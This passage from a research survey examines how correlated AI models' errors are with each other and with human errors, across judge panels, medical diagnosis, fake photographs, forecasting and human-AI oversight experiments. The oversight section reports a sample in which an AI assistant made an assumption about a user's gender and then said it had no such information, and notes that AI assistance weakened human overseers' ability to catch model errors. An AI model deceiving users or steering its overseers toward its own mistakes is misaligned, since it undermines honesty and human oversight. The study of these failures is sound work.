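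*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* shows that unanimity can mislead even among models from different developers. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On the 319 items where all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Errors correlated at 0.44 for the two pairs of judges that shared a developer, only slightly above the average of 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A smaller panel with only the best judge from each developer was worth 1.93 independent votes, less than the full panel was worth. *SynthAVE* found a wider gap between same-family and cross-family pairs, which suggests that lineage matters more on some tasks.

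Li and Hai found an average latent correlation of about 0.6 between open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) from different families. They also worked out what a correlation like that implies for a very large committee. In their model, each member's score on an item has a part that all members share and a part of its own, and the member is wrong if the total passes a cutoff. In a large committee the individual parts cancel, so the majority is wrong whenever the shared part alone passes the cutoff. If each member is right with probability *p*, which is above one half, and the latent correlation is ρ, the majority's error rate approaches a floor:

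error floor = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √ρ)

Here Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If each member is wrong 20% of the time, a committee of unlimited size will be wrong 14% of the time at a correlation of 0.6, and 18% of the time at 0.84, the mean for repeated runs of one model. For members of that accuracy, most of the correlations that Li and Hai measured between families would give such a committee an error rate between 21% and 90% of a single member's. The formula assumes that all members are equally accurate and equally correlated, so it is only a rough guide for real panels.

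Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Yet at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, so a reliable way to recognise a correct minority would have helped far more than extra votes.

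The 87% is not directly comparable with the 60% on Helm. If a question that only one model failed counts as full agreement, chance alone would produce a figure well above one-third. Manrique and colleagues also found that models cluster by ability more than by developer. But they grouped models by how often the models gave the same answer, which puts accurate models together even if their mistakes differ.

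Tan and colleagues found a 9.6% overlap between the repeated errors of a Qwen model and a Llama model, far below these figures. Their method may explain much of the difference. Their questions were open-ended, so there were many possible wrong answers, and they counted an overlap only if the second model also made the error consistently. A model of another lineage may therefore be a better check on open-ended work than the multiple-choice results suggest.

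### Why counts of effective votes differ

Li, Yu and Li calculated the effective size of a panel of 32 AI judges in several ways and got very different answers. They used three sets of 1,000 items about what follows from a sentence or what best explains a situation. Each item had labels from 100 people.

| What the count compares | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong errors | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
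| Distance from the spread of human opinion | 2.3 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Variety of departures from human opinion | 4.2 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Suppose 60% of people say one sentence follows from another, 30% call the pair neutral and 10% say the two conflict. Under the right-or-wrong count, "neutral" and "conflict" count as the same error, since neither is the majority's answer.

The count in the middle row is the number of randomly chosen people whose averaged labels would come as close to the full 60/30/10 split as the AI panel does. On MNLI, the average squared distance from the split would be 0.454 for one person's label and 0.454 / *n* for the averaged labels of *n* people. The AI panel's distance was 0.197, so it came as close as 0.454 / 0.197 = 2.3 people would.

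The count in the bottom row measures how many different directions the judges' departures take. It uses the usual formula for effective votes, but squares the association between each pair of judges before averaging, which makes moderate associations much smaller. If 32 judges all correlated with one another at 0.4, the usual formula would give 2.4 votes and this one would give 5.4.

A panel can have this kind of variety and still be inaccurate, because its judges can err in many directions while their average is far from human opinion. Li and colleagues constructed a case with four judges in which variety rose by 14% while the squared error rose by 25%. For a panel that approves or rejects work, the right-or-wrong count is the most relevant of the three. The variety count would matter more to someone who can check every objection and wants as many different ones as possible.

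More judges of the same kind would add little. Li and colleagues estimate that an unlimited number would be worth 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7 people on the middle measure. On a separate task of labelling toxic comments, a different panel of 32 was worth 1.5 people. The measure favours people, though, because its target is human opinion. It supports using people to find out what people think, but is much weaker evidence of their value on questions where the majority of people could be wrong.

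### Why different models make the same mistakes

One likely cause of shared mistakes is that developers train their models on much of the same text. Any model that learns from the web can pick up misconceptions that are common there, which Tan and colleagues suggest is a source of repeated errors. In experiments by Bommasani and colleagues, systems with shared training data failed the same people more often, which supports this explanation. Models can also learn from text that other models wrote, which could pass errors from one developer's models to another's.

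Training methods may contribute too. After a model has learned from large amounts of text, developers usually train it further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more strongly with accuracy among instruction-trained models. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wu and others of how varied a single model's output is, including its code. Models trained on human feedback produced less varied output, and changing the temperature or prompt did not restore the variety.

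Capable models may also share mistakes because they come to represent the world in similar ways. A model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts it treats as similar. Kim and colleagues point to evidence that researchers can translate one model's lists into another's. Goel and colleagues cite evidence that these representations grow more alike as models improve, even between image models and text models. Two models that represent the same pair of ideas as nearly identical would tend to confuse those ideas in the same way. This explanation is still a conjecture, because similar representations could exist without causing the shared mistakes.

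Models may sometimes make the same mistake because the question makes one wrong answer tempting. Suppose a question has one right answer, two silly ones and one tempting one. Weak models that guess among the wrong answers will agree a third of the time when both are wrong. Better models rule out the silly answers, so when they are wrong they always choose the tempting one. Agreement on wrong answers would then rise with accuracy even if the models had no flaw in common, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot exclude this. People may find the same answers tempting, which would make them a poor check on those questions.

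The hardest questions in the Colombian study were difficult for several reasons. Models tended to choose a concrete option when the right answer was "both" or "none of the above". Two of the ten hardest questions concerned a government resolution that the models did not have, and another depended on a court ruling too recent to be in their training data. Either a lawyer or another AI model could have corrected all 15 models if given those documents.

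Researchers disagree about how much of the overlap in models' mistakes comes from difficulty. Beaumaster and Schrater attributed most of it to difficulty in their card game, while Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, difficulty explained 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, or about 14% with a finer breakdown.

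Part of the conflict comes from different definitions of difficulty. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* counts an item as difficult if people disagreed about it. Beaumaster and Schrater counted a player as hard to read if every model did poorly on that player, so their measure could include a weakness that all the models had learned from similar training. If the models often fail together on items that people agree about, as the low figure of 7% suggests, people could be a useful check on those items.

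### When the answer key is wrong

People write most answer keys, and they make mistakes. If a key is wrong and two models both give the correct answer, the test will record a shared error.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) show that flawed questions and grading can often make copies of a model appear to share a blind spot. For four of the six physics benchmarks they studied, they asked physicists to examine questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. The model was at fault in only 4 of 152 cases on three benchmarks that drew on public sources, and in 8 of 98 on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions. The other cases involved wrong answer keys, unclear questions, or graders that failed to recognise a correct answer. One automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of *P* /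 (3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6*P* / 18.

The experts also repaired a benchmark of 50 questions on condensed matter physics (the physics of solids and liquids). They corrected 29 questions or answers and dropped one question, so the sets before and after are nearly the same. Each model attempted every question four times. The table shows how often the other three attempts were also wrong when one was wrong, calculated from the published scores.

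| Model | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 72% | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 56% |

Much of the apparent persistence came from faults in the benchmark. After the repairs, persistence was still far above the 1% or less expected from independent attempts, although the numbers are small. GPT-5.6-Sol failed all four attempts on one question, Claude Fable 5 on three and Gemini 3.1 Pro on six.

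Errors in the answer key distort the measurement more as models improve, because the models make fewer real errors while the errors in the key remain. The next table shows how large the effect could be if the key is wrong on 5% of questions, each question has four options, and two equally accurate models make unrelated errors. With a perfect key, φ would be 0 in every row, and when both models were wrong, they would give the same wrong answer 33% of the time.

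| Real error rate of each model | Measured φ | Same answer when both count as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.08 | 43% |
| 10% | 0.29 | 78% |
| 5% | 0.47 | 91% |
| 1% | 0.83 | 99% |

Wrong answer keys alone could therefore make better models look more alike. They probably do not explain most of the older results, because those models still made many real errors. At a real error rate of 30%, for example, a key that was wrong on 5% of questions would produce 43% agreement, compared with the 60% that Kim and colleagues found on Helm. For the best current models on an old benchmark, though, wrong keys could account for most of the measured correlation.

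Other evidence of shared error does not depend on a person having solved the problem correctly. Beaumaster and Schrater knew the right answer in their card game because they set each player's hidden convention themselves. Li and Hai planted arithmetic mistakes in half of their maths solutions and bugs in 157 of their 357 programs, then confirmed that the altered programs failed a test.

The answer key in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* is more questionable, because it is the majority label of 100 people. When all nine judges disagreed with the key, about half of their mistaken labels were "contradiction", although only a sixth of all items had that label in the key. The judges may partly have been using a different definition of contradiction. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 effective votes, so ambiguity does not fully explain the judges'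 shared mistakes.

Errors in an answer key also make people look more accurate than they are. Someone who makes the same mistake as whoever wrote the key gets credit for it, while a model that avoids the mistake is marked wrong. A study that uses such a key to compare people with AI will overstate both how often people are right when the models are wrong and how much a human check would help.

Even carefully made tests can contain errors and ambiguities. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from experts in theoretical physics, and GPT-6 Astra got 49 of them right. Several of its answers were first marked wrong but proved correct, because the model had found errors in the human solutions. After the final runs, the researchers also discovered that two problems did not fully specify which conventions to use, so they accepted the models'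 different choices. An expert checking the model against the original solutions would have marked some correct answers wrong.

Few direct measurements of shared error exist for models released in late 2026. Beaumaster and Schrater's results for copies of Claude Opus 5.5 are among them, but the Colombian study covered only earlier models such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2. *TheoPhysEval* includes newer models but is too small to give a reliable estimate. Without internet access, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each solved 46 of its 50 problems. With four errors each, chance alone would produce 0.3 shared errors on average, so a single flawed problem could account for most of the measured overlap. A reliable estimate would need many more problems that these models get wrong, with answers that do not depend on one person's solution, such as programs with planted bugs.

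## Measurements of human and AI mistakes on the same questions

A person and an AI model usually make less similar mistakes than two AI models do, but their mistakes are not independent. In studies of medical diagnosis and fake photographs, people and models failed on the same cases more often than they would by chance. Studies of forecasting report much higher correlations, though these are partly due to how researchers measure error.

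Random guesses also correlate weakly with a model's errors, so a more useful measure is how often people are right when the model is wrong, compared with how often random guesses would be right.

### Medical diagnosis

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with language models on 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where medical professionals submit cases for others to solve. Physicians, more than half of them still in training, had given 40,762 answers, each naming one or more possible conditions in order of likelihood. The researchers gave the same text to five models that are now old (Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0, Llama 2 70B and Mistral Large) and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses.

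The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, and individual physicians did so in 49%. When a model missed the diagnosis, an individual physician named it 30% to 38% of the time, usually listing it first. If their errors had been unrelated, the physician would have named it about 51% of the time, the physicians' rate across all cases. These rates imply a correlation (φ) of about 0.3 between model and physician errors, so the cases the models missed were also harder than average for physicians.

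For the same φ, the more accurate a model is, the smaller the share of its missed cases that physicians diagnose correctly. The 30% figure is for the most accurate model and the 38% figure is for the least accurate, although φ was about 0.3 for both. If a model missed 10% of cases and φ stayed at 0.3, a physician who missed 49% would name the right diagnosis in about 6% of the cases the model missed.

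To combine the answers, Zöller and colleagues used software to convert each diagnosis to a code in SNOMED CT, a standard list of medical terms, so that different names for one disease counted as the same answer. Each diagnosis then earned a score of 1 divided by its rank, so first place earned 1, second place earned 1/2, and so on. They multiplied each score by a weight for the person or AI system that gave the answer, added up the scores for each diagnosis, and ranked the diagnoses by their totals.

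The researchers learned the weights from a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest. A group member gained weight for a correct answer, and gained more when other members were wrong. In a group of five, the only member to get a case right gained 0.8, but no one gained any weight if all five were right. Each model had its own weight, but all physicians shared one because many had solved only a few cases.

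Suppose a model lists pneumonia first and a blood clot in the lung second, while a physician lists only the clot. With equal weights, pneumonia scores 1 and the clot scores 1.5, so the clot moves to the top. Even a physician who is less accurate than the model can therefore promote a diagnosis that the model ranked too low, whereas in a yes-or-no vote the physician could only agree or disagree with the model.

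Wrong answers also tended to differ from one another, since SNOMED CT lists more than 83,000 disorders. Models agreed with each other on the top diagnosis more often than they agreed with physicians, and the difference was especially large when both answers were wrong. Agreement between a physician and a model was therefore better evidence that a diagnosis was correct than agreement between two models.

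Adding one physician improved every model, even though four of the five were more accurate than the average physician. It also improved the combined list from all five models, which alone had outperformed 85% of physicians. The gain was largest for the weakest model and smallest for the strongest. Adding either of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician.

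Groups of five physicians named the right diagnosis more often, in 55% to 65% of the cases that a model missed. If the physicians' errors on those cases had been unrelated, at least one of the five would have named it in 83% to 91% of them. Pooling may explain some of the gap, because it kept only the group's top five diagnoses, but some cases were probably hard for most physicians.

Few studies can show how independent people are of one another. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports that ten human labels were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, but its method cannot test whether people label a given item independently, because it assumes they do. The study drew the ten labels at random from each item's pool, treating the annotators as interchangeable. If half the annotators used a strict definition of contradiction and half a loose one, two strict annotators would make the same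 mistakes on item after item, but the random draws would hide this.

The gains in the medical study may also be larger than they would be in a hospital. Editors may have chosen cases for their educational value, and Zöller and colleagues say the improvements are probably an upper limit for clinical practice. The software could also have matched some diagnoses to the wrong code. It found an exact match for 84% of physicians' diagnoses and 78% of the models', and relied on similarity of meaning for the rest. If it marked a model's correct answer as wrong, the physician would appear to have caught an error the model never made.

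### Fake photographs

*Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) reports a wider gap between people and models in judging whether images are authentic. The study used 200 authentic photographs of the kind that people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as pictures of damaged cars and receipts, and 1,200 fake counterparts made with six image generators. Each of 136 people without forensic training judged 20 images, half of them authentic. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-235B judged all 1,400.

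Across the 999 images that had a definite answer from every model and at least one person, the correlation in correctness was 0.66 to 0.84 between models, but only 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model.

Some of the models' similarity comes from a shared tendency to call images authentic. None of them rejected an authentic photograph, but on average they caught only 44% of the fakes. All four missed 39% of the fakes, compared with about 10% if they had failed independently. People made mistakes in both directions, rejecting 36% of the authentic photographs and accepting 35% of the fakes.

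Random human error also lowers the correlation between people and models. The average image had only about 2.6 human judgments, so chance had a large effect on whether people counted as right. These errors make people look more independent of the models without helping them catch what the models miss.

Most people were right and most models wrong on 18.8% of images. The reverse was true on 10.4%, and both were wrong on 15.2%. All the images that the models got wrong were fakes, and people caught about 55% of them. Random guessing that rejected authentic photographs as often as people did would have caught only 36%, so people had a little information that the models lacked. If one in ten of the photographs that the models accepted were fake, only about one in seven of people's objections to those photographs would be correct.

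People were better than the models at judging their own reliability. Their accuracy rose from about 30% at a confidence of 2 out of 7 to 82% at 7, while GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 65% at 5 to 29% at 7. A system that combined human and model answers could therefore give more weight to people's confident objections.

Using the models differently might help as much as adding people, though. The researchers also combined each answer and its confidence rating into a single score for how fake the image looked. Gemini 3 Flash scored a fake higher than an authentic photograph 81% of the time, compared with 69% for people. The model could distinguish the images better than its verdicts alone showed, so a lower threshold for calling an image fake might catch more fakes without human help.

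The written explanations suggest why people and models failed on different images. Intuition and everyday experience appeared in roughly one in five human explanations and almost never in the models'. For example, one fake image showed burnt toast on a plate with freshly diced tomatoes. All four models confidently judged it authentic, with GPT-5.1 citing its natural lighting and texture. One participant rejected it because nobody would serve burnt food that way. Experience did not always help, as people rejected 51% of the authentic receipts, often because of creases and warping that real receipts have.

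### What forecasting requires

People and models look much more alike in forecasting, where it is also hard to know whose forecast to trust. Someone who knows how accurate a person and an AI are, and how their errors are related, can use almost any new information from either one to improve the combined forecast. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, studied the harder case of a forecaster who does not know how accurate the AI is. The forecaster can easily ask the AI for hundreds of forecasts, but may have to wait months or run expensive experiments to find out which were right.

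They asked when the person can use the AI's forecast and be sure of doing better on average. Let *t* be the true value, *h* the person's forecast and *a* the AI's, all averaging zero. Assume that *h* is already the best forecast the person can make alone. The person now adds a fraction *b* of the AI's forecast, which gives *h* + *ba*. The expected squared error changes by

*b*² Var(*a*) − 2*b* Cov(*t* − *h*, *a*)

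The first term is the cost of adding a noisy quantity. The second is a benefit if the AI's forecast tends to be high when the person's is too low, and low when the person's is too high. Byun and Wilder show that this covariance has two parts:

Cov(*t* − *h*, *a*) = *v* Cov(*t*, *a*) − *c*

Here *v* is the share of the variance in the person's forecasts that is error, and *c* is the covariance between the person's errors and the AI's once the true value is fixed. Suppose the person is sure only that Cov(*t*, *a*) is at least δ and that *c* is at most γ. Then some positive *b* is certain to help exactly when

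γ < *v*δ

and the guaranteed reduction in squared error is (*v*δ − γ)² / Var(*a*).

If the errors are unrelated or negatively correlated, the AI only has to be slightly informative to guarantee some improvement. If they are positively correlated, the AI has to be more informative or the person less accurate. For example, if *t* and *a* each have a variance of 1, *h* has a variance of 0.6, and δ is 0.5, the person's squared error without the AI is 0.40. With unrelated errors, the AI is guaranteed to reduce it to 0.36 or less. With an error correlation of 0.24, the guarantee is only 0.39 or less, and at 0.47 no improvement is guaranteed.

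The algebra is the same with the roles reversed. An organisation that knows how accurate its AI system is, but not how accurate its human advisers are, can be sure of benefiting from their advice only if the same condition holds.

### What the forecasts showed

Byun and Wilder found that human and AI errors were positively correlated in both of their datasets. The first consisted of 181 questions about future events from ForecastBench, with 7,383 human forecasts, and the errors of GPT-5 and human forecasters correlated at 0.963. The second contained predictions of the results of 43 social science survey experiments, and the errors of GPT-5-mini and people correlated at 0.216.

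They then tried to make the models' errors less like people's by changing the prompt. Some prompts told the model to predict the human error and correct for it. Others told it to reason differently from a person or from its own first attempt, or to ignore background information. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and dataset produced a negative correlation. On ForecastBench, telling the model to correct for human errors raised the correlation to 0.995.

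The one success was a contrarian prompt, which asked for an unreasonable forecast in the opposite direction from typical forecasters. On the survey experiments, it changed the correlation from 0.216 to −0.338. The model's squared error rose by about a quarter, but because its errors differed more from the humans', the best guaranteed combination of human and model was 6% better than the human forecasts alone, compared with 3% under the ordinary prompt. On ForecastBench, the same prompt lowered the correlation to 0.498, and the combination improved on the human forecasts by less than 1%.

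The ForecastBench figures deserve little weight, though. The human forecasters had a squared error of 0.514, about twice the 0.25 from always answering 50%. GPT-5 did nearly as badly, and asking it for an unreasonable forecast more than halved its error. Pairing forecasts with the wrong outcomes could produce this pattern and would also make the human and AI errors look more alike.

Forecasting errors can also correlate strongly when the forecasts are unrelated. An error is normally the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so two forecasts of the same event have the same number subtracted from them. Suppose two forecasters choose their forecasts at random, with an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and half the events happen. Their errors will correlate at 0.96. Averaging the two forecasts would barely reduce the error,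 but the correlation does not show that the forecasters share a bias or a way of thinking.

This also affects *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026). Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probabilities of 568 events from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The outcomes were already known. The models' errors had pairwise correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. The models may have seen some of the answers in training, but the mean was still 0.78 after excluding the 154 most suspicious questions. By the formula for effective votes, three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to only 1.18 independent ones.

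Much of that correlation may come from events that none of the models predicted. The models' average squared error was about 0.175. If half the events happened, the errors of two well-calibrated forecasters with that average would have a correlation of about 0.70, even if their forecasts were related only through the outcome. The models were not perfectly calibrated, so this comparison is rough. Spiro contrasts the models' correlation with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, and a fair comparison would require people's errors on the same questions.

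The human crowd on Metaculus was much more accurate than the models, with a squared error of 0.084 compared with 0.161 for the best model. The crowd had an advantage because it combined at least 20 forecasters who could look things up, while each model had only the question and a short background. The comparison still shows that people foresaw many outcomes that these models did not.

### Biases that models may have learned from people

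All three of Spiro's models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Spiro then compared this bias with the crowd's in five subject areas. The questions used were resolved before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so few forecasters could have been copying a language model.

| Subject | Questions | Models' bias | Crowd's bias before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
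| Economics | 20 | +7.9 points | +0.1 points |
| Geopolitics | 90 | +7.4 | +6.8 |
| Health | 34 | +12.1 | −1.6 |
| Society | 31 | +16.7 | +13.3 |
| Technology | 16 | +24.9 | +25.0 |

Across the five subjects, the two sets of biases correlated at 0.87. Spiro concludes that the models inherited human biases by training on the same media and public debate that had shaped the forecasters' expectations. If so, a model's answer may confirm the mistake of the person consulting it.

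The evidence for this is weak. With only five subjects, a correlation of 0.87 just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and without the 16 questions about technology it would be 0.55. Both groups could also appear to share a bias because a few technological advances that everyone expected did not happen. After ChatGPT's release, the correlation was −0.28, but that figure is based on even fewer questions and the change was not statistically significant.

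Better evidence of shared misconceptions comes from wrong answers to school-type questions. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) recorded which of three wrong options models picked when they answered multiple-choice questions incorrectly. A small Qwen model picked the students' most common wrong answer 51.6% of the time and a much larger one 59.3%, compared with 33% expected by chance. The models could have learned these misconceptions from people, or the same options could be tempting to both students and models.

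People and models also make similar mistakes in everyday reasoning. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 models short scenarios with a missing word. In one, soup is on a table, someone turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. The right answer is colder, because the soup is not on the stove, but both people and models often got it wrong. Both did well when the soup was on the stove.

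Gemma 4 12B matched people best of the models. Its performance correlated at 0.89 with people's accuracy across 22 combinations of topic and question format. People often repeated their mistakes when they saw a question again, so inattention does not fully explain the mistakes.

As an alternative to inherited bias, Studdiford and Lupyan argue that people and models make similar mistakes because both reason by matching a situation to familiar patterns. For example, the word "stove" suggests heat even when heat is irrelevant. To test this, they disturbed different groups of artificial neurons in the models. Neurons that responded to a scenario's content contributed more to the match with human answers than neurons that responded to its abstract structure. If this explanation is right, removing human misconceptions from the training data would not be enough to make the models' mistakes differ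 from people's.

The strongest models in that study, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, followed the human pattern of answers less closely than Gemma did. DeepSeek-R1 was right 90% of the time and GPT-5.2 87%, compared with 71% for people. This does not necessarily make people a better check on strong models, because a model can also become less like people by avoiding mistakes that people still make. People would then disagree with it more often without catching more of its errors.

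### Why the correlation varies by task

People and language models probably make the most similar mistakes on questions where both learned the answers from human writing. If most articles about a new technology are too optimistic, a reader and a model trained on those articles are both likely to overestimate it. People also learn through their senses and from events that nobody wrote about. A mechanic may recognise a failing bearing by its sound, and a tenant knows which wall was damp last winter. A model without access to that information could make mistakes that these people would not.

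Studies of perception mostly fit this expectation. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) gave people and models six tests of chart reading and compared which questions each tended to get wrong. The researchers also split the people into two halves and measured how closely the halves' mistakes matched. On all six tests, every model's mistakes matched people's far less closely than that, though some of the models, such as GPT-4V, are now old. Results were similar for the fake photographs and for the distorted images that Steyvers and colleagues used.

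Other results do not fit as well. The soup scenario depends on everyday experience, yet both people and models got it wrong. Diagnosis depends heavily on textbooks, but φ was only about 0.3. The survey experiments produced a correlation of 0.216, even though their subjects, such as immigration and gender norms, are widely discussed in writing. These figures also cannot be ranked reliably, because a φ for right and wrong answers is not equivalent to a correlation between forecasting errors.

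The medical study may understate how much humans can help when they have information the models lack. Its physicians read the same text as the models, so any advantage had to come from their training and judgment. A doctor who examines the patient could notice something the text leaves out. But that advantage would shrink if the doctor wrote the observation down for the model, or if the model could examine images and listen to the patient itself.

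The best way to combine human and AI forecasts can also change between topics within one task. Byun and Wilder fitted weights for the two kinds of forecast on some topics and tested them on another. For survey experiments on immigration, weights learned from other topics gave about six times the squared error of weights learned from immigration experiments. For experiments on framing, which test how the wording of an issue affects opinion, the two sets of weights performed almost equally well. An organisation that has measured how well its staff complement an AI system on one kind of work would therefore have to measure this again before relying on its staff for another kind.

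## Experiments that combine human and AI judgment

Studies of medical diagnosis and fake photographs have shown that people are sometimes right when AI models are wrong. That helps only if the person's answer affects the final decision. Experimenters have tried giving people AI help before they answer, sending each question to either people or the AI, and combining people's answers with the AI's using a formula. The results are mixed. In the largest experiment on overseeing AI, people had a lot to add, but very little of it reached the final answers.

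### What people could add on safety tasks

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared people with AI models on 3,957 questions like those that come up when people oversee AI. Some asked whether an AI assistant's last message was deceptive, or whether a household robot should refuse a task. Others tested factual or cultural knowledge, or asked which of two replies a user had preferred. The researchers recruited 416 people online and collected 35,613 judgments. Usually three people answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the human answer. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since surpassed.

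Without help, people were right on 62.5% of the questions and Sonnet on 65.3%. The table shows how their answers overlapped.

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

A selector that always picked the right answer when either source had it would score 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%. This oracle accuracy is 12.7 points above Sonnet alone.

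People also complemented each model better than the other model did. On the held-out test questions, human and model errors had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. Pairing either model with people gave an oracle accuracy of 78% to 79%, while pairing the two models gave 75%. People corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, despite being slightly less accurate than Gemini overall.

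The clearest human advantage was in recognising unsafe household tasks. When instructions named specific objects and actions, people refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted.

Other corrections were less impressive. On the cultural questions, which made up almost a third of the total, people and models had to mark each of several answers true or false. When Sonnet marked more than one answer true, people were right and Sonnet wrong 96 times, and the reverse happened 23 times. But 93% of these questions had exactly one true answer, so telling Sonnet that might have fixed many of the same errors. On the preference questions, the correct answer was the reply the original user had preferred, but the raters could not read the earlier conversation.

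The researchers also chose tasks that were hard for models, looking for datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%. The most common reason for rejecting a dataset was that models already did too well on it. The screening model scored 95.8% on one test of finding backdoors in programs, for example, and people would have much less to add on tasks like that.

### Why AI help reduced useful dissent

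Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of AI help. In one, Sonnet gave people up to three candidate answers with a short argument for each. In the other, Gemini split the question into subtasks, answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the person. The table shows how each kind of help changed people's accuracy.

| Help | All questions | Questions the model got wrong | Questions the model got right |
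|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 62.5% to 61.7% | 36.7% to 20.6% | up 7.3 points |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 62.5% to 64.5% | 36.2% to 21.8% | up 11.5 points |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of the model's errors. With Sonnet's candidate answers, the oracle accuracy (what a perfect selector would achieve) fell from 78.0% for unassisted answers to about 72.4% for assisted ones.

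To prevent this, the researchers had shuffled the candidate answers and hidden Sonnet's confidence, so nobody could tell which was its top answer. People still tended to choose that answer. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong and another candidate was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on the deception questions and 16% on the preference questions.

In one deception question, a user asked which statement about eating disorders matched their demographic group. The AI assistant chose "statistically less likely", which assumed that the user was male, and then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three unassisted people recognised this as deceptive. Sonnet argued for the right answer with the right reason, but also argued for the wrong answer, on the grounds that the assistant had truthfully admitted to not knowing. Two of the three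 people who read both arguments chose the wrong answer.

Gemini's subtasks left people little to do. On the cultural questions, Gemini filled in 96% of them, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

The researchers collected each condition in a separate study, so these comparisons are not a randomised experiment. Some of the harm came from poor help. On one set of factual questions, the models could search the web when they answered alone but not when they helped people, and Sonnet's candidate answers lowered human accuracy by 26 points. But people also did worse with help where search was not an issue. They recognised 89.7% of detailed unsafe robot plans without help, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks.

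An earlier study found a milder version of the same problem. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to questions on which the model had low confidence. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. But people improved mostly on questions the model had already answered correctly, where their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points. On the questions it got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could have been due to chance.

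### Why routing misses confident errors

Routing avoids this influence if people answer alone, but it needs a rule for choosing between the two answers. The simplest rule uses the human answer when the model's confidence is below a threshold. Other rules pick the answer given with more confidence, or use both confidence levels to estimate how likely each answer is to be right.

Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, adjustment and human–model pairing. They used the test results to pick the best rule for each combination, yet the final answers were on average 0.3 points less accurate than those of the better source, human or model. That baseline was demanding, because nobody would know in advance which source was better on each dataset. Across all the test questions together, the best rule for combining Sonnet with unassisted people scored 68.0%, compared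 with 67.0% for Sonnet alone. A selector that always picked the right source would have scored 79.1%.

Some arithmetic shows what a rule has to achieve. Let *q*₀ be people's accuracy when the model is wrong and *q*₁ their accuracy when it is right. If *w* is the chance that the model is wrong on a question, the model's expected accuracy is 1 − *w* and people's is *wq*₀ + (1 − *w*)*q*₁. People are the better choice when

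*w* > (1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₁ + *q*₀)

Unassisted people answered correctly about 37% of the time when Sonnet was wrong (*q*₀) and about 76% of the time when it was right (*q*₁), so routing a question to them improves accuracy when Sonnet has more than a 39% chance of being wrong. When people are given candidate answers from Sonnet, the threshold rises to about 44%. This calculation assumes that people's accuracy depends only on whether Sonnet is right, but it shows that a routing rule has to find questions that Sonnet is unusually likely to get wrong.

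Models' stated confidence is only a partial guide to which answers are wrong. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, Sonnet's confidence was higher for the right one 73% of the time and Gemini's 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. Adjusting confidence to match past accuracy does not solve this. A model that is right on 65% of questions and reports 65% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

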